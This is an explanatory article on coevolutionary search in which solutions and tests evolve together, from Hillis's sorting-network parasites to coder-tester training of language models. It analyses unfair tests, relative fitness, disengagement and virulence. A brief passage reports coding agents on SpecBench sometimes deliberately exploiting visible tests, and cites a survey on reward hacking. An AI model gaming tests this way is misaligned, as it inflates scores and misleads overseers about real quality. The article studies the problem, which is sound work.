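# Coevolving solutions and test cases, from host-parasite sorting networks to coder-tester self-play

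## What does it mean to evolve solutions and tests together?

Coevolving solutions and tests is a way of searching for something that works, such as a sorting procedure or a computer program, by improving two populations at once. One population holds candidate solutions, and the other holds the tests used to score them. The search keeps changing the tests so that they continue to expose faults in the solutions. W. Daniel Hillis introduced this method in 1990 for networks that sort numbers. Other researchers later applied it to evolved programs and, more recently, to language models that write both the programs and the tests. Nobody has to write a good set of tests in advance, but this also means that nobody has checked whether the tests a solution passes are good ones.

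Ordinary evolutionary search has only the first population, the candidate solutions. It starts with a set of candidates, often random ones, and a fitness function scores each on how well it does the job. Selection picks the higher scorers as parents. Mutation makes small random changes to copies of them, and crossover combines parts of two parents. The offspring replace the weaker candidates, and the cycle repeats, often for hundreds of generations. When the candidates are programs, the method is called genetic programming. The search gets all its information about the goal from the fitness function, so a flaw in that function misdirects the whole search.

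When a solution must handle many inputs, its fitness is usually the number of test cases it passes, but there are usually too many possible cases to run them all. An ordinary search can take a random sample. *Co-evolutionary search in asymmetric spaces* presents a second population, made up of tests, as a replacement for the random sample that concentrates on the cases hardest for the current solutions. In each generation, the search runs solutions against tests. A solution's fitness rises with the number of tests it passes, and a test's fitness rises with the number of solutions that fail it. Selection and mutation then act on each population separately, so solutions and tests can take different forms, such as programs and lists of numbers. The hope is for an arms race in which harder tests lead to better solutions, which lead to harder tests.

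With N solutions and N tests, running every solution against every test takes N² runs, while pairing each solution with one test takes only N. O'Reilly, Toutouh and colleagues (2020) point out in *Adversarial Genetic Programming for Cyber Security* that using fewer runs reduces accuracy, because the scores of solutions run against different tests are not strictly comparable.

In software, the usual test is a unit test, which pairs an input with the output that the code must give for it. *Learning to Generate Unit Tests for Automated Debugging* (Prasad, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2025) calls such a pair valid if the task description allows the input and every correct program would return that output. In the paper's example, a function finds the next palindromic number. Pairing 120 with 121 makes a valid test, but pairing 120 with 122 does not, because the output is wrong. The word "apple"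 cannot be used in a valid test because it is not an allowed input.

The source of a test's correct output is called an oracle. It may be a formal specification, a trusted reference program or a person. Generating inputs is easier than obtaining the correct outputs. Mutation can easily produce a new list of numbers, for example, but it has no comparable way to produce the correct answer for that list. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues count nearly four decades of research on generating inputs automatically, and judge the automation of oracles comparatively neglected and less well solved.

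### Three programs and five tests

Suppose the task is to return the largest element of a non-empty list of integers. Program A is correct. Program B returns the last element. Program C keeps a running maximum but starts it at 0, so it fails when every number is negative. Running all three on five tests gives a pass/fail table with one row per program and one column per test.

| | t1: `[5]` → 5 | t2: `[3, 1]` → 3 | t3: `[-2, -7]` → -2 | t4: `[2, 9]` → 2 | t5: `[]` → 0 | Passes |
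|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | pass | pass | pass | fail | fail | 3 |
| B (last element) | pass | fail | fail | fail | fail | 1 |
| C (maximum starts at 0) | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass | 3 |
| Programs that fail the test | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | |

Test t4 has the wrong expected output, since the largest element of `[2, 9]` is 9. Test t5 uses an empty list, which the task rules out; A and B raise an error on it, while C returns its starting value. The correct program and a broken one tie for first place. A tester that earns a point for every failure scores highest with t4, even though that test's expected output is wrong.

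Test t1 is a trivial test, since every current solution passes it and it separates none of them. Tests t2 and t3 are discriminating tests, which correct solutions pass and some wrong ones fail. Tests t4 and t5 are unfair tests, which a correct solution fails because either the expected output is wrong or the input lies outside the specification. *ATGen* (2025) trains a language model to write tests against faulty programs. It counts a test as good only if the expected output matches that of a reference solution and the faulty program returns something different. Against program B, t1 meets only the first condition. Test t4 makes B fail, but only because t4's expected output is wrong.

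The two unfair tests do different damage. Every program fails t4, so it doesn't change the ranking of the programs, but it harms the tester's side because it earns the most and so gets the most offspring. Test t5 earns less, but it lifts C level with A. Without it, A would lead with 3 passes to C's 2 and B's 1. *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) scores generated programs by the same row totals, and justifies this by arguing that incorrect tests rarely favour incorrect solutions. Test t4 fits that argument because it favours no program, but t5 favours the incorrect C over the correct A. The paper measures the quality of a set of tests by "reward precision", the probability that a correct solution outscores a wrong one. Here it is one half, because A outscores B but not C.

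Rewarding the tester differently helps only partly. *A Comparison of Evaluation Methods in Coevolution* (Yo and de Jong, 2019) describes a count of "distinctions", which gives a test one point for each pair of solutions where one passes the test and the other fails. Under this rule, the five tests earn 0, 2, 2, 0 and 2. The wrong answer in t4 now earns no points, but t5 earns as much as the two good tests. Swapping A with C and t3 with t5 leaves the table's pattern of passes and fails unchanged, so any rule that uses only that pattern must give A and C equal scores, and t3 and t5 equal scores too. Breaking these ties requires information from outside the table, which an oracle supplies.

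Without program A, as might happen early in a search before a correct program has been found, only B and C remain, and both fail t3. This makes t3 an out-of-reach test, meaning a fair test that no current solution passes, although some possible solution would. Both programs also fail t4, so a designer can't tell from the results that t3 is worth keeping for later and t4 should be thrown away. Neither test helps selection choose between B and C. When all the tests are like that, or all are like t1, the search stalls, which is known as disengagement.

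Tests can also contradict one another, which makes the set unsolvable. Suppose we add t6, `[2, 9]` → 9, which is fair and which all three programs pass. No program can pass both t4 and t6, because they require different outputs (2 and 9) for the same input. The best possible score on the six tests is therefore five, and a search that runs until some program passes all six will never stop.

Without t6, the remaining five tests are solvable, but an incorrect program can pass them all. Program D does so by returning the first element of the list, or 0 if the list is empty, although this is wrong whenever the largest element comes later in the list. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A pass rate may track correctness before a search selects for it, but then the search also selects incorrect programs that pass. D's perfect score comes partly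 from the unfair tests, but D also passes the fair tests t1, t2 and t3, so those alone would not have exposed it.

The same gap appears in much larger programs. *SpecBench* (2026) gave coding agents 30 systems-level programming tasks, with one set of tests visible and another hidden. High scores on the visible tests could substantially overstate how well the software met its specification, more so on longer tasks. Agents sometimes exploited the tests deliberately, but more often they failed to make separate features work together. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that a high score on the stand-in usually goes with real quality early in training, but that this link breaks as optimisation leads to outputs for which the stand-in was never a good guide.

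### Relative and absolute fitness

Every total in the table is a relative fitness, meaning a score against the current opponents, whereas absolute fitness is a score against a fixed outside standard. *Coevolution of Camouflage* (2023) illustrates the difference with a foot race and a game of chess. The order of finish ranks the runners, but a stopwatch can also measure each runner's absolute speed. Chess has no equivalent measurement, so players can learn how good they are only by playing one another.

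The list task does allow a rough absolute measure. Each program can be run on all 12 lists of one or two elements made from -1, 0 and 1, where the right answers are obvious. Program A gets all 12 right, C gets 10, and B and D each get 9, even though D has a perfect relative score.

A solution's relative score can change even when the solution doesn't. If t5 disappears from the test population, C drops from 3 passes to 2 with no change to its code. Even a steadily rising score may only mean that the tests have become easier. *Inheritance as an Admission Test for LLM Prompt Merge Operators* (2026) evolves prompts by having them compete, and adds a fixed benchmark as an external measure because a relative score alone cannot establish progress. In *The challenge of accurate evaluation*, de Jong points out that changes in the opponents are not guaranteed to produce progress either.

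Sometimes relative scores are the only ones available. *Coevolutionary Principles* describes the field as concerned with problems for which no evaluation function is present or known, and games are the standard case. For solutions and tests, relative scores are more often used to save computation, as an experiment by Yo and de Jong illustrates. They evolved update rules for a row of nine on/off cells, where a good rule makes the row settle into whichever state most cells started in. Only 512 starting patterns exist, so they could compute every rule's absolute score. Their baseline tested each rule on all 512 patterns in every generation. The coevolving versions used a population of 64 patterns, and with the same number of runs all of them found better rules than the baseline, most clearly early in the search.

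The correct answer for each pattern was known, so evolving the tests changed only which cases were run, and the tests could not be wrong in the way t4 is. The evolving tests were compared with exhaustive testing, but a random sample of 64 patterns would also have taken less computation. Without that control, we can't tell how much of the gain came from evolving the tests. Yo and de Jong also tracked the correlation between relative and absolute scores. In single runs it could turn negative for some generations, which means that rules with higher relative scores tended to have lower absolute scores.

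A small set of tests can nevertheless be enough. De Jong reports a proof, from his work with Jordan Pollack, that for any given set of solutions, a limited set of tests gives exactly the same comparisons as all possible tests would. For A, B and C, two tests are enough, `[3, 1]` → 3 and `[-7, -2]` → -2. A passes both, C passes only the first and B only the second. These results correctly show that A is better than B and C, and that neither B nor C is strictly better than the other, since each handles lists that the other gets wrong. The fair tests in the table make C look better than B throughout. If program D is added, the two tests are no longer enough, because C and D get the same results on both but differ on `[2, 9]`. Which tests are enough therefore depends on which solutions are present. This is the best argument for letting the tests change, and it assumes that their expected outputs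 are right.

### From evolution to the training of language models

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and its weights set the probability of each next token. In reinforcement learning, the model answers a question, some procedure gives the answer a reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make well-rewarded answers more likely. The answers sampled for one question correspond to the population in an evolutionary algorithm, and the reward corresponds to fitness, but there is no crossover and no population survives from one round to the next. In coder-tester training, one model writes programs and another writes tests for them, or a single model does both in separate roles.

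A common algorithm for this is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each question the model samples a group of answers, 64 of them in that paper, and each answer receives a reward. The algorithm then computes an "advantage" for each answer:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

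A positive advantage makes the tokens of that answer more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely. PPO, an older method, uses a second network to estimate the expected reward, while GRPO uses the group mean. GRPO also limits the size of each update and penalises drift from a reference copy of the model. The rewards in DeepSeekMath came from a trained scoring model. Other work uses an automatic checker that gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, as *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes.

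"Group relative" and relative fitness are different things. If the checker has the right answer, the reward is absolute, and an answer is compared with the others in its group only when the reward is converted into an advantage. When a tester under training writes the tests, the reward becomes relative too.

If A, B and C are three sampled answers and their passes are the rewards, the mean is 2.33 and the standard deviation is 0.94, so A and C each get an advantage of +0.71 and B gets -1.41. Training then reinforces C's bug as strongly as A's correct code. With only the fair tests, the rewards are 3, 1 and 2, and the advantages become +1.22 for A, -1.22 for B and zero for C. If all three had scored alike, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the group, which is another case of disengagement.

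*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, points out that dividing by the spread produces larger advantages on questions where nearly all answers succeed or nearly all fail. One success among eight answers gets an advantage of 2.65, while each of four successes among eight would get 1. This is helpful when the lone success is the first correct program, but harmful when it is a program like D, the only one to satisfy t4.

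The same arithmetic applies to the tester. If it is rewarded for each failure, the five tests earn 0, 1, 2, 3 and 2, which give advantages of about -1.57, -0.59, +0.39, +1.37 and +0.39. One update would push the tester most strongly towards t4, less strongly but equally towards t3 and the out-of-specification t5, and away from t2, even though t2 is a good test.

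## What did Hillis's parasites do for sorting networks?

Hillis's candidate solutions were sorting networks, which sort a fixed number of values by comparing them two at a time, in an order that doesn't depend on the results of earlier comparisons. Each value travels on its own line. A comparator joins two lines and puts the smaller value on the upper line and the larger on the lower one. Comparators that touch different lines can work at the same time, which suits hardware. *Depth-13 Sorting Networks for 28 Channels* (2025) lists graphics processors, programmable chips and cryptographic protocols among the uses. The size of a network, which Hillis was trying to reduce, is its number of comparators. Its depth is the largest number of comparators on any path from input to output.

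Four values need five comparators: (1,2), (3,4), (1,3), (2,4) and (2,3), where the numbers name the lines. Given the list 4, 2, 3, 1, the first two comparators sort each half, which gives 2, 4, 1, 3. The next two bring the smallest value to the top line and the largest to the bottom line, which gives 1, 3, 2, 4. The last one puts the middle pair in order.

### Why 0s and 1s are enough

A sorting network has to sort every possible list of inputs, and there are infinitely many. By the zero-one principle, a network with n inputs that sorts all 2ⁿ strings of 0s and 1s will sort any list, so only those strings need to be checked. That means 16 checks for four inputs and 65,536 for 16 inputs.

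To see why, suppose a network sorts some list incorrectly and leaves a 7 above a 5 in its output. Suppose we then replace every number in the input greater than 5 with a 1 and every other number with a 0. This never reverses the order of two numbers, so each comparator moves the digits as it moved the numbers they replaced. If two numbers became the same digit, swapping them makes no difference. The output now has a 1 above a 0, so any network that fails on some list also fails on at least one binary string.

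Without its last comparator, (2,3), the four-input network turns the 16 binary strings into only six output patterns: 0000, 0001, 0011, 0101, 0111 and 1111. Only 0101 is out of order. Four inputs lead to it (0101, 0110, 1001 and 1010), and the broken network sorts the other 12 correctly. Ten tests drawn at random all miss the fault with probability 0.75¹⁰, or about 5.6%.

A population of tests that evolves by earning points for failures does better. Each of the four strings this network fails to sort earns a point and the other 12 earn nothing, so the four are copied more often. Mutation produces them easily, since eight of the 12 harmless strings are one changed digit away from one of the four. A test that has evolved into one of the four catches the fault every time.

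With 16 inputs, faults can be much harder to find by random testing. According to the notes at Wolfram Science, letting a network missort even one of the 2ⁿ binary strings greatly reduces the number of comparators it needs, so a search for small networks will keep finding ones that are almost right. A network that fails on one string out of 65,536 scores 99.998%. Random testing would need about 196,000 draws to have a 95% chance of finding that failure, three times as many as checking every string once.

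### The experiment

Hillis (1990), in *Co-evolving parasites improve simulated evolution as an optimization procedure*, recounts how the smallest known sorting network for 16 inputs shrank during the 1960s. In 1962, Bose and Nelson found a network with 65 comparators and conjectured that nobody could do better. Batcher, and independently Floyd and Knuth, got down to 63 in 1964. Shapiro found a network with 62 in 1969, and Green found one with 60 later that year.

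Hillis worked at Thinking Machines Corporation, which made the Connection Machine, a computer with 65,536 processors. He used it to evolve a population of 65,536 networks. Each genome had 60 sites, and each site held two copies of a gene, as paired chromosomes do. The network got one comparator from a site whose copies matched and two from a site whose copies differed, so a genome could yield anything from 60 to 120 comparators. Hillis chose the lower limit so that the search could match Green's network, though this also meant that the search could never beat it.

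Most of the smallest known networks began with the same 32 comparators, so Hillis gave these to every genome in the first generation and filled the remaining sites at random. This was a large head start, because a good opening for 16 lines does much of the sorting before the evolved part begins, just as the first four comparators in the four-input example leave only one pattern for the fifth to fix.

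A network's score was the percentage of test lists it sorted, estimated from a random sample. Size was not part of the score. Small networks evolved because the genes were paired. If a network needed both of two differing copies of a gene, its offspring might inherit only one and no longer sort properly, so networks with few such sites bred more reliably.

In each generation the better-scoring half of the population bred. Each chromosome pair crossed over once, and mutation changed about one site in a thousand. The networks were placed on a grid whose opposite edges were joined. They mated with near neighbours, and the offspring took their parents' places, so related networks stayed close together.

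In runs of up to 5,000 generations without parasites, one good solution, or a few equally good ones, usually appeared early and spread. If there were several, each took over an area of the grid. Crosses between networks from different areas didn't work, and once borders had formed between the areas, progress usually stopped. The best network had 65 comparators, the same number Bose and Nelson had reached 28 years earlier.

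Hillis then put a second population, which he called parasites, on the same grid. Each parasite was a set of 10 to 20 tests. A network's score now depended only on the parasite at its grid location, and the parasite scored a point for each of its tests that the network failed. The best network from these runs had 61 comparators, one fewer than Shapiro's 62 but one more than Green's 60.

Ray's short summary of the work, *Coevolution* (1996), describes a test list's fitness as the number of sorting algorithms that couldn't sort it. In Hillis's own account, each parasite faced only the network at its location, a difference that mattered in later experiments.

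### Two explanations and their evidence

Hillis gave two reasons for the improvement. The first is that parasites kept the population from settling on a local optimum, a solution that no small change improves although better ones exist. Sorting networks are prone to this. evolution.ml's *How Composite Novelty Overcomes Deception and Discovers Minimal Sorting Networks* calls the problem deceptive because shrinking a network further may require a drastic change that first makes it worse. Under fixed scoring, a good but flawed network can spread and persist. With parasites, the more common such a network becomes, the more the parasites gain by exposing its flaw. Its score then falls, and rarer designs can spread. Hillis reports that runs with fixed scoring tended to get stuck after a few hundred generations, while runs with parasites showed no such tendency even after tens of thousands.

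The second reason is that parasites reduced wasted testing. After the first few generations, nearly all viable networks sorted most of the random tests, so those tests no longer helped tell better networks from worse ones. The tests that still did depended on which solutions had evolved and differed across the grid, so nobody could have picked them in advance. Parasites supplied such tests where they were needed, and a few per network were enough.

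The parasites account for only part of the saving in computation. Running 65,536 networks on all 65,536 binary strings would take about 4.3 billion runs in every generation, while 10 to 20 tests per network would take between 0.66 and 1.3 million. But a random sample of 20 tests takes as many runs as an evolved set of 20. The parasites save computation only in that a smaller sample could be enough with them, and Hillis does not give the size of the sample he used without them, so the size of that saving is unknown.

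The support for both explanations is thin. Hillis writes that runs with parasites were consistently better and faster, but he gives figures only for the best network of each kind, 61 with parasites and 65 without. He doesn't report the number of runs, the average or the spread, so a reader can't tell how often a run with parasites reached 61 or how much of the gap was luck. He himself called the results preliminary. Cartlidge and Bullock, who later tried parasites of reduced virulence on sorting networks, misreport the 65 as 64.

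The runs with parasites were also allowed to go on longer. Some lasted tens of thousands of generations, while the runs without parasites stopped at 5,000 or earlier. More time would have helped the runs without parasites little if they really stalled after a few hundred generations, but Hillis shows no curves to confirm that they did. He also gives the population size only for the runs without parasites.

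The most serious gap is the lack of a comparison between evolving tests and tests varied in other ways. Hillis tried changing the tests over time, making them differ from place to place on the grid, and letting them evolve. He described only the third method, because it had given the most interesting results. Any change of tests, even a random one, might dislodge a network that has settled on a flawed design, and the published figures don't separate that effect from the effect of tests bred to find the flaw. The experiment shows that a search with evolving tests can find very good sorting networks, but not whether the tests had to evolve.

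### Was it the parasites or the grid?

Hillis used the grid in both kinds of run, so the grid alone can't account for the difference between 65 and 61. The improvement could still have depended on it, because a parasite on a grid adapts to nearby networks. The same tests might help much less if they were applied to the whole population.

In *An Examination of Coevolutionary Learning*, a master's thesis supervised by Melanie Mitchell, Williams (2004) ran the controls that Hillis's paper lacks, though on another problem. Each solution was a formula that had to reproduce a curved surface to within 0.01 at each of 676 points, and each test was one of those points. A grid of 50 by 50 cells held 2,500 formulas and, in the coevolving versions, 2,500 tests. A run succeeded if a correct formula appeared within 500 generations and survived for 50.

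Williams compared five ways of scoring the formulas, with 50 runs of each:

| How a formula was scored | Successful runs out of 50 |
|---|---|
| On the nine evolving tests in and around its own cell | 39 |
| On all 2,500 evolving tests | 26 |
| On nine points drawn at random each generation | 7 |
| On all 676 points, with more credit for points that few formulas got right | 6 |
| On all 676 points, counted equally | 0 |

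Neither Hillis's paper nor Yo and de Jong's experiment with rows of cells included the comparison in the row with nine random points. Those formulas faced as many tests as the ones in the top row, and the tests changed every generation, but only 7 runs succeeded, compared with 39 in the top row. Merely changing the tests therefore explains little of the advantage on this problem. Testing on fewer points did help somewhat, since scoring on every point equally never worked.

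Local testing also seems to have helped, with 39 successes against 26 for formulas that all faced the same tests. But the two groups also differed in the number of tests per formula, which was nine in the first and 2,500 in the second. In the second group, each test's score still came from the formula in its own cell, and every method kept selection on the grid. These runs therefore don't show how coevolution would have done without a grid.

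Williams also examined Hillis's idea that parasites preserve variety. He measured how many different sets of points the formulas solved and how evenly the population was spread over those sets. Variety stayed high in both coevolving versions until a correct formula took over. When one group of formulas began to dominate, the tests shifted to its weaknesses and restored the balance, much as Hillis had described. But variety alone was evidently not enough, because it was also high under the method that gave extra credit for neglected points, which succeeded only 6 times.

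When all formulas were evaluated on the same tests, clusters of tests kept returning to regions that the formulas had solved before. Williams took this as a sign that the formulas were losing abilities they had evolved earlier, and suggested that this happened because the tests could not target local weaknesses.

Williams's figures need some caution, because an earlier study of the same problem found a much smaller advantage. In 1997, Pagie and Hogeweg ran three of the five methods 20 times each. Coevolution succeeded 9 times and random testing 7 times, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Williams traced part of the discrepancy to the starting tests. Pagie and Hogeweg had started every test at a single point near the centre, and when he did the same, his success rate for coevolution fell to about theirs. Even with Pagie's help, he never found out why random testing had worked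 better for them (35% against his 14%). So even on the same problem, the advantage of evolved tests over random ones depends heavily on how the search is set up.

Other experiments also favor coevolution but don't establish why it helps. In *A comparison of evolutionary and coevolutionary search*, Pagie and Mitchell used a version of the majority task that Yo and de Jong later used, and found good rules in 86 of 100 coevolutionary runs against 2 of 100 ordinary evolutionary runs. Mitchell, Thomure and Williams again found, on function approximation, that coevolution on a grid was far more successful than the other grid-based methods they tried, but they still did not know precisely why. *The role of speciation in spatial coevolutionary function approximation* (2007) likewise describes the benefit of space as increasingly accepted and the process behind it as not yet fully understood. These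 experiments make Hillis's explanations more plausible, but since none of them used sorting networks, they can't show how much the parasites contributed to his 61-exchange network.

### The records since then

Nobody has published a 16-input network smaller than Green's. *Smallest and fastest sorting networks for a given number of inputs* lists 60 as the best known size for 16 inputs and 57 as the proven lower bound, so a smaller network could still exist. Dobbelaere's own search program also found a network of size 60, and its last three layers are identical to those of Green's.

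The smallest known sorting network for 13 inputs uses 45 comparisons, a size Hugues Juillé's network reached in the 1990s. *Minimal number of comparisons needed for n-element sorting network*, an entry in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), records the conjecture that the true minimums are 45 for 13 inputs and 60 for 16. Juillé's network is sometimes mentioned together with Hillis's, but it shows only that a 45-comparison network exists, not that evolving the tests helps to find one.

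Proofs of the minimum number of comparators stop at 12 inputs, just short of these cases. *An Answer to the Bose–Nelson Sorting Problem for 11 and 12 Channels* (2020) showed that 11 inputs need 35 comparators and 12 inputs need 39, and a formally verified program checked the result. Under an older rule, adding an nth input requires at least log₂ n more comparators, rounded up. For 13 inputs that gives 39 + 4 = 43, the lower bound in *Optimal sorting networks*, a status page checked in August 2026. Dobbelaere's table has a tighter lower bound of 44, which would leave only 44 and 45 as possible minimums.

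Some later records came from exploiting the problem's structure. In *Using Symmetry and Evolutionary Search to Minimize Sorting Networks*, Valsalam and Miikkulainen (2013) used symmetry to divide the task into easier steps, then used evolutionary search to find which comparators tend to occur in small networks. They beat size records that had stood for decades, and Dobbelaere's program has since further reduced the smallest known sizes for 18 to 23 inputs.

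### Why these tests could not be unfair

Hillis's parasites consisted only of inputs. They didn't need to include the right answers, because an ordinary sorting routine can compute the exact output for any list with little computation. For a string of 0s and 1s, counting the 1s is enough to determine the sorted output.

This rules out both kinds of unfair test. A parasite could not gain from a wrong expected output, as t4 did in the table of programs that return the largest element, because parasites did not set the expected outputs. It could not gain from a forbidden input, as t5 did, because a sorting network must handle every list of the right length. The tests could not contradict one another, because each list has only one sorted order, so a correct network passes them all. A parasite could therefore raise its score only by finding a list that the network sorted incorrectly. Most programs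 lack an oracle that gives the correct output for every valid input.

The same oracle also supplies an absolute measure. Beating the parasites at one grid location is only a relative success, but running all 65,536 binary strings through a network establishes whether it sorts. Hillis printed his 61-comparator network, so any reader can run this check. It takes too much computation to repeat for every candidate in every generation, but little for a single finished network. Larger networks can also be checked independently. *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes an AI agent that equalled the record of 180 comparators for 31 inputs. Two separately written programs confirmed the result.

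In Hillis's experiment, the evolving tests only had to guide the search, because the result could be checked against a fixed standard. Even with the right answers guaranteed, the tests could still become too easy or too hard for the networks.

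## What happens when the tests become too hard or too easy?

Disengagement begins when all the solutions fail every test they meet, or all pass every test, so selection can't favor one solution over another. Selection among the tests stops too, because all the tests do equally well.

Rewarding tests for every solution they defeat can make the tests too hard for any solution to pass. Cartlidge's (2004) doctoral thesis, *Rules of Engagement*, describes a search in which most tests already defeat every solution they are run against. Only the few tests that some solutions still pass can separate better solutions from worse ones. Those tests defeat fewer solutions, so they score lower and leave fewer offspring. They become rarer each generation until none are left and every solution scores zero.

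When no solution passes any test, the search keeps running but picks parents at random. Mutation still changes their offspring. Most changes to a good solution make it worse, and selection no longer removes the worse copies, so the population gradually loses what it had gained. Biologists call such undirected change drift. It lasts until mutation produces a solution that passes some test, or a test that some solution can pass.

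Tests can also become too easy. Once a correct sorting network has spread through the population, no list can defeat it, so every test scores zero and the tests drift. Cartlidge expects drifting tests to become easier, which lets faulty mutants of the correct network survive and accumulate. A search that doesn't save its best network could therefore find a correct one and then lose it. Cartlidge compares the problem to school-leaving exams in England and Wales, where 38.9% of mathematics students got the top grade in 2003 and universities found it harder to tell the best applicants apart.

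Equal scores don't always mean that every test is too hard or too easy. If each solution meets only a few tests, the solutions may all score alike by bad luck, even though other tests in the population would distinguish them. In that case, drawing new tests can end the stall at once.

### Why the tests usually get ahead

A solution has to pass every test, while a test needs to expose only one flaw. Olsson's *A Host-Parasite Genetic Algorithm for Asymmetric Tasks* points out another difference. The search assumes that some solution passes every possible test, which would mean that no test can defeat every possible solution. The solutions are therefore evolving towards a fixed goal, while the tests only have to defeat the current solutions, which is easy early in a search, when all the solutions are poor.

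The usual algorithm nevertheless gives both populations the same number of generations. *Co-evolutionary search in asymmetric spaces*, Olsson's later paper, calls this a hidden assumption and argues that one population may need to wait while the other catches up. His algorithm evolves one population at a time:

1. Evolve the solutions against unchanging tests until one solution passes all the current and stored tests, then store that solution.
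2. Evolve the tests against unchanging solutions until every current and stored solution fails at least one test, then store a test that defeats the newest stored solution.
3. Repeat until a solution passes every possible test.

The second step ends as soon as every solution fails at least one test, so the tests are unlikely to become much too hard for the solutions. Olsson tried the algorithm on small sorting networks, with 30 networks and 30 tests. With six inputs, the algorithm took fewer than 4 generations on average to find a test that the best network failed, and 218 to find a network that passed that test. With seven inputs, the averages were 10 and 535. Evolving the networks therefore took 97–98% of all generations. Olsson concludes that when both sides get equal time, most of the tests the search breeds are redundant.

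Olsson's algorithm examined less than two thirds as many individuals as the usual one before it found a correct network, but it ran networks on tests more often. Each run scores only the side that is evolving, whereas in the usual algorithm it helps to score both a network and a test. His figures are good evidence that finding a hard test is much easier than passing it, at least for small networks. They don't show that his algorithm saves computation, and he calls the results preliminary.

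### Rewarding tests that sometimes lose

Another approach keeps both populations evolving but changes how it rewards tests. Cartlidge and Bullock, in *Learning lessons from the common cold*, took the idea from natural parasites, which often do better if they don't harm their hosts too badly. The virus that causes myxomatosis, for example, killed more than 99% of infected rabbits when it reached Australia in 1950, but milder strains later spread because a rabbit that lives longer has more time to pass the virus on. In coevolution, virulence means how strongly the search rewards tests for defeating solutions, and it is highest when every extra defeat earns a test more. Cartlidge and Bullock instead gave a test the highest fitness when solutions won 25% of their contests against it, and less when they won more or fewer.

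They first tried this in 2002 on a counting game that has no real solutions or tests. There were 25 hosts, each a string of 100 bits, and 25 parasites, each a pair of such strings. A host's count was its number of 1s, and a parasite's count was the number of positions where at least one of its two strings had a 1. The higher count won. Every string started as all 0s, and each bit had a 5% chance of mutating.

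The second string gives the parasites an advantage. If all bits are random, a host has 1s at 50 positions on average, while a parasite has them at 75, because both of its strings have a 0 at a given position only a quarter of the time. With three strings, the parasite average is 87.5. The populations drift towards these averages when selection stops.

Under maximum virulence, both populations improved quickly at first, but from about generation 75 to generation 450 the parasites won every contest. During that time the hosts fell back to about 50% 1s and the parasites to about 75%. Chance mutations eventually made the contests competitive again. When the parasites had three strings, the contests became one-sided within one or two generations and stayed that way, partly because chance is far less likely to close the larger gap. With random bits, the gap between a host and a two-string parasite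 is 25, or about 3.8 standard deviations, while the gap for a three-string parasite is 37.5, or about 6.3.

With the 25% target, the populations stayed engaged even when the parasites had three strings, and both reached higher counts than under maximum virulence. Cartlidge and Bullock picked the graphs by hand, though they call them representative, and they give no averages for this game.

The thesis has a more controlled comparison, in which each parasite had only one string but 75% of its mutations produced a 1. In one run under maximum virulence, the populations were disengaged from generation 250 to 500. Cartlidge repeated that run with the same random numbers but lowered the virulence at generation 250, and the populations stayed engaged. This is only one pair of runs, but they were identical until the virulence changed.

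Lower virulence doesn't help once the populations have fully separated. Cartlidge started some runs with the parasites already ahead and measured how long the populations took to meet again. Across 30 runs at each setting, virulence made no difference to that time.

The formula he used shows why:

f(x, λ) = 2x/λ − x²/λ²

Here f is the parasite's fitness, and x is its wins divided by the wins of the most successful parasite in that generation. The designer sets the virulence, λ, between 0.5 and 1. The formula is equivalent to 1 − (1 − x/λ)², so fitness reaches its maximum of 1 when x equals λ.

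At λ = 1, the curve rises from 0 for a parasite that never wins to 0.75 at x = 0.5 and 1 at x = 1. At λ = 0.75, it rises to 0.89 at x = 0.5, peaks at x = 0.75 and drops back to 0.89 at x = 1, so a parasite that always wins has the same fitness as one that wins half the time. Even this small drop affects selection, because these experiments chose parents by tournament, which compares a few individuals and breeds the fittest, so only the order of the fitness values matters.

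If every parasite wins every contest, however, every x is 1 and all the parasites have equal fitness whatever the value of λ. The formula can favour parasites that sometimes lose only if the population contains some.

Cartlidge also ran hosts against parasites drawn at random in each generation. Those hosts had about 60% 1s, while coevolving hosts that stayed engaged had about 30 percentage points more. Disengaged hosts drifted to 50% 1s. A coevolutionary search that spends long periods disengaged can therefore do worse than one that uses random tests.

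### Does it help with sorting networks?

Cartlidge and Bullock then evolved networks of 45 comparators to sort 13 inputs. Each parasite held 40 lists, and each network faced one parasite per generation. They ran each condition 30 times with populations of 25, 50 and 100, and gave every population size the same computing time. Following the zero-one principle, they measured the networks' absolute fitness on all 8,192 binary strings of length 13.

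Moderate virulence clearly produced better networks when the population was 25, but the gain shrank as the population grew. We would expect this if moderate virulence works by preventing disengagement, because in a small population it is more likely that every member of one side happens to beat every member of the other. The argument is indirect, though, since the paper doesn't report how often the networks and tests disengaged. Cartlidge and Bullock call the results suggestive but not conclusive.

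In the thesis, Cartlidge repeated the experiment with populations of up to 225, both with and without a grid. Lower virulence won at every population size on the grid, but without the grid its advantage again shrank in larger populations. Cartlidge suggests that a parasite on a grid keeps meeting the same family of networks and becomes specialised in defeating it, however large the whole population is. If so, Hillis's grid may have made his parasites too strong for their neighbours, and his search might have benefited from milder ones despite its population of 65,536, though nobody has tested this at that scale.

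Like Hillis, Cartlidge compared evolved tests with random ones, but he averaged 30 runs of each kind. Without a grid, evolved tests at maximum virulence did not do significantly better than random ones until the population reached 100. Williams had found a large advantage for evolved tests on his curved surface. The two studies differ in too many ways to say why their results differ, but Cartlidge found long periods of disengagement in individual runs, which would cancel much of the benefit of choosing tests well.

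All of these sorting results are averages of how many input strings the best network sorted, so a higher average doesn't necessarily mean that more runs produced a network that sorts all of them.

### The cost of easier tests

In the counting game, the hosts under moderate virulence never became perfect. Cartlidge and Bullock suspected the fixed target was the cause, because it rewards parasites for letting hosts win. The thesis reports a test of this in which a single population played the game against itself, so that neither side could get ahead. Maximum virulence (λ = 1) works best when disengagement isn't a danger. After 600 generations, the average share of 1s over 30 runs was 99.1% at λ = 1, 94.8% at λ = 0.75 and 75.1% at λ = 0.5.

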